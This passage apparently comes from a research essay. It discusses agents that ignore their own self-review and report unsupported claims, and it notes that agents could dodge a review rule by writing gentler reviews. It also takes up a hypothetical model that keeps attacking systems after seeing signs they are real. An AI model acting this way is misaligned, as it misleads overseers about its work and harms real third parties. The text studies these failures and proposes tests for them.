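Fei and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the models, because the same patterns appear in all eight agents. Each agent combines a model with a harness, the software that lets the model run code, use files and call tools. Six of the models ran in the Claude Code harness, and the other two each ran in its own harness. No model ran in more than one harness, so the study can't separate the effects of the harness and the model. All eight agents also had the same kind of task, with a final self-review that they were free to ignore.

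Fei and colleagues attribute the most common failure partly to the system around the model, because nothing required the review to result in changes to the report. They suggest that software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They doubt that this would help when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, because the software would have nothing to compare.

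They did not add such a loop to any agent, and they say it remains an open question whether changes to the surrounding system could close the gap. A fairly simple experiment could test this. One group of agents would have to resolve every serious flaw in its self-review before finishing, and another would get the same extra time with no such rule. Experts would judge the reports without knowing which group each came from. The experts should also check whether agents in the first group started writing gentler reviews, since that would be an easy way to get around the rule.

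### Evidence that gets too little weight

An agent can also have the evidence it needs but give it too little weight. Suppose a model's instructions for a security test describe its surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. The model finds signs that the systems it is attacking are real, but continues the attack.

This can be interpreted as a failure of the assess stage. The model expected a simulation and treated evidence to the contrary as unimportant. If so, a better detector would make little difference, because the failure came after detection.

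Alternatively, the model may have judged the evidence correctly and gone ahead anyway. A better way to weigh evidence would help a model that misjudges it, but wouldn't stop a reckless one.

A record of the model's actions might look the same whether the model failed to recognize that a system was real or recognized it and continued anyway. Fault injection could help distinguish the two. Researchers could plant signs of a real system in a sealed simulation, vary how convincing they are, and ask the model at each point how likely it thinks the system is to be real. If it gives a high probability and continues anyway, poor assessment is not the main problem.
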